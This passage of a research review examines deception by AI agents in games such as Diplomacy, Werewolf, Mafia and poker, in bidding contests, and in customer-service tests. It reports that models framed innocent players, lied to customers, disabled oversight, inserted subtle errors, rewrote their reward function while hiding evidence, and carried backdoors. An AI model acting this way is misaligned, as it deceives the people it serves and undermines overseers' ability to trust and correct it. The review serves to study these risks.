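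*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) provides the kind of count that the audit lacks. It reports on 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Unlike Cicero's opponents in Meta's games, these people knew that some of the other players were programs.

To find broken commitments, the researchers had people translate 8,878 passages from earlier human games into a standard notation for meaning. A phrase such as "I'll move to Sweden" became a record of who would move and where. They then trained a program to do this translation and compared the moves each player had promised with the orders that player submitted. They counted any mismatch as a broken commitment, even if the player had changed plans without telling anyone.

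| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans were more deceptive than Cicero. This is true per message, but Cicero sent more messages. Both middle rows cover every pairing of a person with a copy of Cicero, so their totals are directly comparable. People broke 63 commitments to Cicero, and Cicero broke 53 to people, a difference small enough to be chance. In a game, Cicero and a human ally could therefore be expected to break about the same number of commitments to each other, with Cicero's spread over more messages.

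The detection method also makes many mistakes. Experts checked about 4,800 messages and found that it had caught 20 of the 28 broken commitments but wrongly flagged another 19 messages. False alarms affected about 0.4% of messages, which is large compared with the rates in the table. If they were equally common for people and for Cicero, the relative difference between their true rates would be larger than the table suggests. But the method sometimes invented a move when a player replied only "Sure", so differences in writing style could also distort the comparison.

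The method also can't detect most of what made the audit's examples striking. It detects specific moves, not false offers of friendship, and uses only the previous message as context. It would miss the phone call and probably the conditional offer to protect England. A low rate of broken commitments is therefore compatible with the audit's examples.

The researchers also asked people to label their own lies. People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5%, by the message counts in the table), but only 45 of their messages to each other (about 2%). Cicero did not label its messages, so there is no matching figure for it. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's of being lies, but these suspicions are poor evidence because people correctly identified only five lies among the messages between humans.

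Cicero was also less persuasive than people. People adopted 10.9% of the moves Cicero suggested to them, compared with 21.1% of the moves other people suggested. Yet copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good.

This suggests that Cicero won mainly through its moves. To test the value of its messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games played only by copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three either wrote normally, sent only messages about game actions, or sent random messages from old games. Copies that sent only messages about game actions did best, gaining an estimated 0.2 supply centres over those that sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

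The result is little evidence of whether deceiving people helps, because no people took part. In Meta's own simulations, the benefit of messaging depended on who received the messages. A version of Cicero that neither sent messages nor took account of them scored 10.5% against six normal copies, not far below the 14.3% that equal players would average. Against six programs that imitated human players, the silent version scored 10.8% and the normal version scored 32.0%. Those imitators were unusually easy to influence, since many friendly messages made them friendlier almost regardless of the content. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned further games in which Cicero would play against people but could send only messages about moves, which would be a fairer test of how much its other messages contribute.

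## Experiments with language models that play to win

Imitation, planning and filters all shaped what Cicero wrote, so its game records rarely show which of them caused a particular falsehood. Experiments with language models can vary one influence at a time. Researchers can test instructed deception by giving a model a role that nobody can play honestly, and spontaneous deception by not telling it that it may lie. They can test learned deception by comparing its behaviour before and after rewarding it for winning.

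### Roles that require deception

Blood on the Clocktower is a party game similar to Werewolf. The evil players, led by a Demon, know who their teammates are, while the good players know only their own roles. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Many good roles have a power that reveals something about other players, so evil players claim roles they don't hold and invent information to match.

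Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first, about 430 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on Elo, the chess rating system. With that lead, Astra would be expected to beat Opus 4.6 in about 92% of games.

In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5, and its scheme went as follows:

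1. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil.
2. One of its teammates was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even if the Baron is dead. In a private message, the Baron offered to be sacrificed. It pointed out that an Undertaker, a good player who learns the role of anyone executed, could then back up the Demon's story.
3. The Demon accused the Baron, and the good players executed it.
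4. The Undertaker announced that the dead player had been the Baron, and concluded that the Investigator's information was real.
5. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table. It survived to the end, and the evil team won.

The Demon made a true accusation but misled the good players about how it knew. In its message, the Baron also gave a reason for the sacrifice, citing what the Undertaker would learn and whom the other players would then trust. This is close to what Ward's test for intention requires, because the sacrifice would have been pointless if the other players' trust had been fixed in advance. The stated reason may not be the real cause of the move, but researchers could check by replaying the position and telling the Baron that the game has no Undertaker.

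The 430-point gap reflects skill at seeing through lies as well as telling them, because each model plays on both the good and evil teams. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language summary of the results, reports that OpenAI's models have the advantage when they play good, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost level when they play evil. Patel also picked out the most striking schemes, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. According to Blanco, the benchmark's website has 538 games with every player's reasoning, so others could count how often such schemes occur.

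Weaker models deceive less impressively. In the game Among Us, impostors secretly kill crewmates and then try to avoid being voted out at meetings. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Maria Milkowski and Tim Weninger ran 1,100 games of four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. Google's Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, and only 2.2% as false statements.

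Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods but not vagueness. Their experiment can't test this, because it used only one model and no version of it without safety training. Their category of equivocation may also be too broad. Their example is a player who says they were near Storage earlier but "didn't really see what happened", which an innocent player might also say. Equivocation was the most common category for crewmates as well as impostors, so some of it was probably ordinary vagueness.

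No type of deception predicted which side won. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, and the researchers interpret the equivocation as a response to suspicion. But a game with more meetings gives players more chances both to equivocate and to eject someone.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared a language model's deception with people's. They ran 35 games of Mafia (also called Werewolf), each played by ten copies of GPT-4o, two of which were mafia. They took 28 human games from an existing dataset. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and guessed which two players were the mafia. It guessed several times per game, each time from a transcript that covered one more day of play.

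| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one mafia player | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Expected from random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Found both mafia players | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Expected from random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, but their comparison is weak evidence for that. The human games had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier and accounts for about 2.5 points of the 6-point gap in the first row. The averages also count the same games several times. By day four, the detector had found at least one mafia player in seven of nine GPT-4o games, compared with five of eight human games.

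GPT-4o's messages were also much longer than people's, averaging 110 words compared with six. The detector might have struggled with the GPT-4o games because ten copies of one model write alike whether they are lying or not. In that case, its difficulty finding the mafia would not show that they were skilled at deceiving. A fairer comparison would have people and models play in the same games, with human judges.

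### Lying without permission

Models that deceive in these games are doing what their role requires, so the results show that they can deceive but not whether they are inclined to. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing inclination by varying whether the players had permission to lie.

In their game, 20 copies of GPT-5 mini each manage some industry and an army, and all depend on a shared natural environment. If it runs out, everyone loses. A player can attack one neighbour per turn and seize some of its industry. In the runs relevant to deception, players also told their neighbours whom, if anyone, they would attack next turn. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the players then did.

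Without permission to lie, 44% of declarations were false. When the prompt said that lying was allowed, the figure rose to 65%. The researchers divided the false declarations into three types:

- A **bluff** announces an attack that never comes.
- A **diversion** names one target, but the player attacks another.
- A **backstab** promises peace, but the player attacks.

Diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs stayed between 0.4% and 2%, which leaves bluffs at roughly 26% without permission and 30% with it. The backstab rate is a share of all declarations, so players could still have broken a large share of their promises of peace if they made few.

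The prompt in the 44% condition did not mention lying, so the result shows how GPT-5 mini behaves without instructions about honesty. It does not show that the model lies when told not to.

It is also unclear how many of these declarations were lies. As with Cicero's promises, a mismatch between words and actions could result from a changed plan. A player declares its target on one turn and attacks on the next. By then, the target may have built up its army or been eliminated, or the player may have lost the forces it was going to use. Bhandary and colleagues count all such mismatches as lies, although a player that announced an attack and then became too weak to carry it out has not lied.

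The increase from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deliberate deception than either figure alone, because battles upset plans whether or not players have permission to lie. But permission could have made players less careful about keeping to an honest declaration. Runs with permission also had slightly more fighting, about 344 attacks per run compared with 312 to 321, which would disrupt more plans. Asking each player to privately record its real plan when it makes its declaration would help separate these explanations, though a player might not record it honestly.

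*The Point of No Return* (2026) tests four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on Bluff, a card game in which a player puts cards face down and announces their rank. The player has already chosen the cards, so a later change of plan can't explain a false announcement. The prompts never tell the models to deceive, but deceiving is useful in the game. The experiment looks for the point in a model's written reasoning at which it commits to deceiving. Still, a false announcement is a normal move in Bluff, so it is weaker evidence of a model's inclinations than a false promise of peace would be.

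### Training on wins and losses

Giving a model permission or a role does not change the model itself. To find out how reward changes a model, researchers have to train one and compare it with its earlier versions. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The main experiments used a version with 4 billion parameters.

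The language model was trained in two stages on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, games in which a hidden team tries to avoid exposure by the majority. Three similar games, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, were kept for testing.

In the first stage, the model imitated turns from 292 games won by stronger language models, which taught it to produce sensible messages and legal moves. In the second stage, it practised against Google's Gemma-3-27B and received a reward that depended on whether its team won. It played each starting position eight times, and training made its choices more likely when a game went better than average and less likely when it went worse.

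For example, if the model won two of the eight games and made no invalid moves, each choice in the wins would get a weight of +1.73 and each choice in the losses −0.58. These weights are the results measured in standard deviations from their average. A penalty also kept the model from moving too far from the imitation stage. The reward included no measure of honesty. A false accusation in a game the model won got the same weight as its votes and truthful remarks in that game.

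Claude Sonnet 5.5 then labelled the model's speeches from 720 test games. It had access to every player's role but not to which version of the model was speaking. "Framing" means accusing a player the speaker knows is innocent, and a white lie is feigned agreement, praise, thanks or reassurance. The first three rows below give shares of the hidden players' speeches, and the others give win rates over all six games.

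| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 reward updates | After 240 reward updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| White lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Hidden team beats Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden team beats Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority beats Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
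| Majority beats Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |

He and colleagues conclude that reward changed how the hidden players deceived, but not how much. The players shifted from factual claims that the game record could disprove to accusations that it could not. For instance, one spy in Resistance, who knew that Robert was loyal, said, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious."

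The table also shows that more than half of the fall in known falsehoods happened during imitation, before the model received any reward for winning. Most of the rise in framing came afterwards.

The claim that the amount of deception stayed the same is less well supported. The figures for known falsehoods leave out Undercover, a game in which hidden players have a different secret word from everyone else and try to blend in. After 180 updates, the model's hidden players copied the majority's description in half of their speeches there, so the claim depends partly on how one counts this copying. The speech labels also come from a single training run. Ten further runs reproduced other changes, such as better-coordinated voting, but the paper gives no figures for framing or known falsehoods in those runs.

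Training with reward helped the hidden team only against the opponent it had trained with. After 180 updates, its win rate had risen by 22 points against Gemma but had not changed against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training. With 360 games per version, chance could hide a gain of a few points, but not one of 22. The majority team improved by 16 points against Qwen3.8-27B, so the new opponent was not simply too strong to beat.

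This is much more like the luring that Ahmadi and colleagues studied, which depends on a particular opponent's mistakes, than like bluffing in two-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. Similarly, He and colleagues suggest that the deception had adapted to Gemma, and that training against a wider range of opponents might produce deception that works more generally.

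But hidden players also got better at parts of the game that involve no speech, so framing may not have been the reason for the extra wins. In Resistance, spies win by secretly sabotaging missions. They sabotaged missions 64% of the time after imitation and 98% after 180 updates. By 240 updates, the sabotage rate had fallen to 60% and the hidden team was winning less often, although framing had become more common. Researchers could measure the effect of framing by replaying games with the false accusations replaced by neutral remarks.

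### Pressure to win without training

A model can also respond to competition without any change to its parameters. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models compete for contracts across 50 scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o checks those statements against the profiles.

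After a contest, the bidder reads the record, including its opponent's statements and the results, works out what to do differently, and rewrites its written strategy. The researchers allowed one rewrite. The results below are for bidders that had neither permission to deceive nor guidance towards honesty or deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Turns containing deception, before and after |
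|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

Every model won more contracts and deceived in more of its turns. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception because deception helps them win. But DeepSeek had the largest rise in deception and the smallest rise in wins, while Grok deceived least and still won 40% of its contracts. The bidders had also seen what their opponents said, so they may have won more by learning to write better bids.

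The experiment included bidders that were guided towards honesty as they rewrote their strategies. These bidders also won often, and Gemini won every contract. But the auditor found more than five separate deceptive claims per contest from the honesty-guided versions of Gemini and Kimi, compared with fewer than four from the versions without guidance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that honest bidders need more intense rhetoric. By the researchers' own definition, however, the figure counts false claims, so these bidders were not honest and their success is weak evidence about whether honesty can win.

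Ying and colleagues also argue that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations. They took strategies developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine contracts with strategies guided towards deception, while Qwen won 67% with one guided towards honesty, a difference of only three contracts.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a game theory term for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once most players use it. Rewriting a strategy once can't establish this, and the procedure involves no real selection because it keeps the new strategy without checking whether it works better than the old one. The experiment does show that a model that has lost a contest and is asked to reflect on it often decides to deceive.

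The bidders' deception seems to have been deliberate. In the versions without guidance, Gemini chose deception in 80% of its recorded reflections and Qwen in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, these bidders identified every deception the auditor had found. This suggests that they met the third condition of Ward's definition, that the deceiver does not believe the false claim.

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, separated the effect of a goal from that of experience. They used eight-player games of Werewolf with a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. In each game, they could change one player's objective in its prompt without changing its role. The player could be told to care only about its own survival or to secretly help the other team. They tested four models, with 30 games for each combination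 of model, role and objective.

The villagers won about 71% of games when everyone pursued their normal objective. A single selfish player on their side cut this by 14 percentage points on average, although few of the individual drops were large enough to rule out chance. When Doctors were told to survive, the rate at which they protected themselves rose from 6% to 38% for Qwen 3.5 and from 15% to 70% for Gemma 4. A Seer working for the werewolves reduced the villagers' win rate the most, by up to 57 points.

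The players' private reasoning and votes changed with their objectives, but their public speech changed little. Fauchard and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and found that the reasoning clustered by objective, while the speeches mostly did not. Part of this contrast is unsurprising, since a model told to sabotage its team will naturally mention sabotage when it reasons. The speeches still differed somewhat, as selfish Seers revealed their role in 20% of their remarks, compared with 36% for cooperative Seers.

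All these changes came from a sentence or two in a prompt, without any training. The model may only be playing a selfish or treacherous character, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to test that. Models chose what to report about Alpha, a fictional character with an investment portfolio, and were told in the prompt that their own performance was scored separately. Changing the model's score shifted its preference for reporting by about 6 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while changing Alpha's gains shifted it by only 1 and 3 points.

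The models therefore responded to more than the character's interests. However, the comparison was exploratory and the two kinds of payoff had no common scale, so the difference may partly reflect how large each payoff seemed. A score mentioned in a prompt is also only text and, unlike the reward in He and colleagues' experiment, never changes the model.

### Reward pressure and human text

Models often deceived in these experiments before anyone trained them with rewards or asked them to learn from a loss. When playing as a hidden player, untrained Qwen3 framed innocent players in 17% of its speeches. In the bidding contest, between 84% and 94% of first bids contained at least one falsehood, even when the models had no permission to deceive. The models could have learned all of these tactics from the human writing they were trained on, which includes sales pitches, negotiations and accounts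 of games like Mafia.

The training method makes this hard to rule out because it raises or lowers the probability of things the model did in practice games. If a model never accused an innocent player, there would be no such accusations to reinforce. He and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training teaches new abilities or only changes how often a model uses existing ones. Their results fit the second view, in which the model learned to frame innocent players through imitation and reward made it do so more often.

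Even the "untrained" versions do not show only what a model learns from human text. Developers train models like GPT-5 mini with rewards before release. He and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3 that had already been trained to follow instructions, then trained it to imitate games played by GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o and Gemma. Some of the deception it copied may therefore have come from another model's reward training.

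Ataraxos is better evidence than the language-model experiments that reward can produce deception from scratch, because it learned to bluff in Stratego without any human games. The language-model experiments support the narrower claim that rewarding a model for winning can make it deceive in ways that are harder to disprove, without any instruction to do so, and can leave it with habits suited to one opponent. The experiment by He and colleagues is the main support, because it is the only one here that rewarded a model and compared it with earlier versions of itself.

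Two further experiments could strengthen that case. Researchers could repeat the training with wins and losses assigned at random. If framing still increased, the cause would be practice alone, not the reward for winning. They could also train a small model from scratch on text without accounts of social deduction games, then give it the same rewards. The text would still contain other examples of lying, but if the model began with little framing and ended with as much as Qwen3, that would suggest that reward can produce the tactic without examples from such games.

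## Risk: does deception carry over from games to other settings?

A false accusation in Resistance can make the other players lose a game. It would matter much more if a model that learned to frame innocent players also began to mislead its users, without anyone intending it. People can also deceive deliberately by taking a program built to bluff and using it against opponents who never agreed to play against a machine.

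### Two views of the risk

On one view, unintended deception is more dangerous than designed deception because developers can limit where a program bluffs only if they expect it to bluff. Unintended deception also shows that the developer's control has failed somewhere, so other things may have gone wrong too.

Starace and colleagues cite tests in which language models from several companies disabled oversight mechanisms or slipped subtle errors into their work. They argue that rules covering only systems built to deceive would miss such behaviour. They also say that no reward signal had encouraged the models to misrepresent anything. The tests can't establish this, because companies train these models with rewards and outsiders can't check everything those rewards reinforced.

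On the other view, the risk depends on what a system can do, to whom, and whether those people agreed to it. Starace and colleagues also argue for this view and base their proposal on it. They point out that a deceptive program made for a game and one made for fraud may share the same architecture and training, and that the builder's purpose doesn't change what either can do. Biology laboratories already handle a pathogen this way, according to what it does to a host rather than why someone is studying it.

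The two views conflict less than they seem to, because intention affects risk through what developers can predict and what they would do about a problem. Suppose two companies run chatbots that tell the same lies to the same kinds of customers, and only one of the companies wanted this. The customers lose the same amount either way. The company that wanted honesty will presumably fix its chatbot when it finds out, which makes unintended deception less dangerous in that respect. But it may take longer to find out, and it doesn't know when else the chatbot lies.

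Nor does unintended deception always arrive without safeguards, as Cicero's imperfect filters show.

### What a bet can do and what a sentence can do

The poker program Libratus can only fold, call or raise. These moves mean nothing outside poker, so it could not mislead anyone about a loan or a medical test. Its algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), can solve other games, but someone would have to define the moves and payoffs of each new game and compute a new strategy.

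*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) removes much of that limit. As Starace and colleagues describe the method, it first sorts what a player might say into a small number of strategies. A version of CFR then works out how often to use each strategy in each situation, and further training teaches a language model to write messages that carry out the resulting policy. When playing a werewolf, the agent claims roles it doesn't hold and invents investigation results.

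CFR helps to choose the Werewolf agent's lies much as it chooses Libratus's bluffs, but the lies are in ordinary language. The two programs differ far more in what they could do outside their games than in where their deception came from. Starace and colleagues note that someone could connect the Werewolf model to any text chat. Its calculated strategies would be of little use there because they are specific to Werewolf, but the training method would still work if someone applied it to another kind of conversation.

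Anyone can use a model's skill at inventing cover stories, unless the developer has trained the model to refuse. An inclination to deceive is more worrying in one respect, because the model could deceive people in conversations where nobody asked for or wanted deception.

Researchers who train models on these games disagree about how far deception learned in a game carries over to other settings. According to *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which also trains a language model on Werewolf, bluffing in a game is "fundamentally different from real-world deception". This is reasonable as a moral distinction, since the players have agreed to the bluffing, but it may not hold for the model, because training changes the same parameters that the model would use in any other conversation.

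In the *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) experiment, language models wrote down lessons from their own games, and DeepSeek-V3.1 built up a file of deceptive strategies in plain English. The researchers caution that the same procedure could produce deceptive prompts for use outside games. The model would not have to change, since anyone can paste text from one prompt into another. The researchers did not test whether the lessons work outside games.

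### Evidence from other kinds of training

The obvious experiment would measure a model's honesty in ordinary tasks before and after training it to win a game by deception. No such study seems to have been published, though one could easily have been missed. He and colleagues tested their model on games it had not trained on, but these also involved hidden teams or roles. The closest evidence comes from models that learned bad behavior in other ways.

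Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical advice into an ordinary dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They then used MASK, a benchmark that uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes and a second prompt to pressure it to say something else. For example, a model that knows a product contains harmful substances might have to answer a customer who asks whether the product is safe.

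Training Qwen2.5-7B on data that was 1% bad lowered its honesty score by 25% compared with the original model, and left the score more than 30% below that of a copy trained only on the ordinary data. The same 1% lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 8%.

A second benchmark, DeceptionBench, gave less consistent results. It checks whether a model's final answer contradicts the belief it expresses in its reasoning. These are the shares of deceptive answers:

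| Bad medical data in the mixture | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | – | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | – |
| 50% | 26.7% | – |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% bad data before it clearly becomes more deceptive. But at 50% bad data, its deception rate was back within a percentage point of where it started, so the peak at 30% may be chance. Qwen's deception rate rises more steadily, but the percentages imply a test of roughly 180 questions, so the increase from 18.9% to 22.8% is a difference of about seven answers.

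The experiment shows that a bad habit learned in a narrow setting can spread beyond it, and that some models are much more susceptible than others. But it is a poor guide to the effects of game training. The medical examples show an assistant giving harmful falsehoods to someone who relies on it, which is close to what the honesty tests look for. A Werewolf prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and gives it a role that requires lying. The model might learn to lie only when its role calls for it, a habit that would never appear at a help desk. It might also learn to say whatever helps it win, and that habit would carry over to help-desk work.

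Another of their experiments is closer to a game because it selected conversations by score. Llama-3.1-8B played a therapist, and a second model played users who rated their satisfaction. Some users were "biased", meaning they might reward unethical replies. The researchers then trained Llama on its highest-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, 28.8% at 20% and 36.5% when all were biased. The paper emphasises the 30.5% result, but that increase is small enough to be noise. The 36.5% result is better evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest without anyone asking it to be.

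Starace and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Denison and others rewarded models for flattery and then for simple forms of cheating. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function and hide the evidence, without having practised either. Milder misbehaviour carried over to worse misbehaviour, but again the training was not in a game.

### Customer service under pressure

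A separate question is whether a model that can deceive on request will also do so unprompted. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests language models as customer-service agents in 112 cases across eight areas, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In 64 of the cases, the written policy entitles the customer to what they want.

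Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the policy requires. The researchers count only the cases it gets right, which excludes most false statements made by mistake. The model then talks to a simulated customer with either no conflicting incentive, a private business goal such as keeping the refund money in-house, or an explicit instruction to deny the claim and give a false reason. With no conflicting incentive, the models for which the paper gives figures lied in at most 2.1% of cases.

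The researchers also varied how far the customer trusted the agent. These are the lying rates of five of the 18 models when trust was low:

| Model | Business goal only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Gemini and DeepSeek lie about equally often when told to, but when they have a reason to lie and no instruction, DeepSeek lies nearly six times as often as Gemini. The instructed prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the second column measures more than obedience to a single sentence. Testing the models only with instructions to lie would have missed the difference.

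The models lied about as often to a trusting customer as to a distrustful one, but their lies worked much more often on the trusting one. Among the 11 models that lied most under a business goal alone, about 18% of lies succeeded against a distrustful customer and 58% against a trusting one. The customer was a program with a fixed rule for when to check the policy, so these figures don't measure human gullibility. They do illustrate why, on the second view, risk depends partly on who is being lied to.

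The researchers also used KnownLieBench to train Llama-3.1-8B, with reassuring results. Rewarding the model for reaching the outcome the company preferred changed its lying rate, which began at 51%, by 0 to 2 percentage points across three training methods. Rewarding the lies themselves, as labelled by another model, raised the rate from 47% by 5 points with one method and 8 with another. None of these increases was distinguishable from noise.

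However, the largest of them had a 95% interval from −1 to +15 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and ran each method twice. Only 10% of the practice conversations ended the way the company wanted, which left few successes to reinforce. The one method that kept generating new conversations during training ran for 50 steps, whereas He and colleagues trained their game player for at least 180 updates.

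Training in the opposite direction worked better. Imitating conversations in which the customer got what the policy promised cut the lying rate from 51% to 40%. This result is relevant to Starace and colleagues' argument that unintended deception is the harder problem. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and others, who deliberately trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave a certain year. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. Starace and colleagues reason that if developers can't remove deception they know about, they have even less chance of removing deception they never anticipated.

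But Hubinger's models behaved well unless the trigger appeared, so safety training had little bad behaviour to correct. Llama lied to customers openly and often, and a small amount of training made it lie less, though its lying rate was still 40%. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that how visible the deception is during training may matter more than whether anyone put it there on purpose.

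Researchers could also use KnownLieBench to run the missing test of whether deception learned in games carries over to other settings. They could train one copy of a model to win as a werewolf and another, for just as long, to win as a villager, who has no reason to lie. If the werewolf copy then lied more to customers and the villager copy did not, the deception would have carried over. Repeating the experiment with prompts that never mention a game would show whether labeling the task as a game had limited the lying to the game.

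### Poker bots on real-money sites

A program's deception can also cause harm in the game it was built to play. When Libratus beat four professionals in 2017, it won $1,766,250 in chips, not cash, and the professionals had agreed to play a machine. On a gambling site, the same kind of bluffing can take real money from someone who thinks they are playing a person.

Patrickson, in *AI Poker Bots*, quotes GGPoker's terms, under which any decision at the table "must be made solely by you", and WPT Global's ban on robots. Players who join these sites accept that opponents will bluff, but not that an opponent may be software.

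The best-documented sums are one poker site's refunds. 888poker (2024) reported that in 2023 it blocked 161 accounts and returned $362,893 to 4,068 players, or about $89 per player and $2,250 per blocked account. Its refunds since 2021 totaled over $1.2 million. The figures include people who followed a program's advice while playing, so the share due to fully automated bots is unknown. They exclude accounts that 888poker failed to catch.

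Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) describes a much larger operation. A group of Russian students built a bot that beat university programs in computer poker competitions in 2012 and 2013. They let partners run copies of it for a share of the winnings, and later sold it to anyone who wanted it. Bloomberg gives no total for what human players lost, but its reporter describes players complaining and leaving the sites. Some private poker clubs invited bots in because customers don't stay at empty tables.

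In October 2026, the poker site QQPK banned 724 accounts for automated play and other serious violations, and promised $300,000 in compensation. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (2026) reports a far higher estimate from an anonymous analyst, who attributed about 17.5 million of 24 million reviewed hands to some 12,000 bot accounts. Nobody has independently verified that estimate, but the analyst published 11,469 of the account names and found no matches when running the same filters on a similar number of PokerStars tournaments.

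These bots deceive opponents by bluffing and by passing for human, and the bluffing is probably less harmful. A bot has to bluff to play well, and opponents expect bluffs, but they don't expect to face a program that never tires and can play at dozens of tables. The operator is responsible for making the bot seem human, and programs some of that pretence directly. Patrickson describes a developer, Matt Mazur, who ran a bot on PokerStars for nearly two years and modelled its mouse clicks on his own so that it wouldn't always click the same spot.

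The poker cases are evidence against the idea that intended deception is the safe kind. The developers fully understood what their programs did, and the programs only played poker. Thousands of people still lost money, because the operators ran the programs without the consent that makes a bluff harmless. Since the programs were so narrow, the damage was limited to money that people had brought to a poker table.

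### The Deception Research Levels

Starace and colleagues turn the second view into a procedure for research projects, which they call the Deception Research Levels. An evaluator first checks whether the system deceives under Ward's definition, then scores it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

- **Pillar implication:** how many of five ethical principles misuse could violate. The principles are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, justice and being explainable.
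- **Severity:** how bad the worst harm would be, regardless of how likely it is.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone could undo the harm, with 4 meaning that nobody could.
- **Scale:** how many people it could affect.
- **Vulnerability:** whether it would fall on people less able to protect themselves, such as children.

The highest score sets the level, regardless of the researchers' stated purpose. Level 1 requires ordinary research ethics and documentation. Level 2 adds access controls and limits on what researchers publish. From level 3, anyone who builds a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect and counter it. Level 4 also requires researchers to notify a regulator, undergo outside security audits and redact what they publish.

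Starace and colleagues applied the scheme to eight published projects, including these five:

| Project | Pillars | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solly, the Liar's Poker program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Werewolf agent trained with CFR | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cicero | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model trained to supply insecure code | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
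| Lobbying system | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The insecure-code model has an average score of 2, the same as Cicero's, but its training taught it only to harm users without telling them. Starace and colleagues think an average would hide the main problem, which is why the rule uses the highest score instead.

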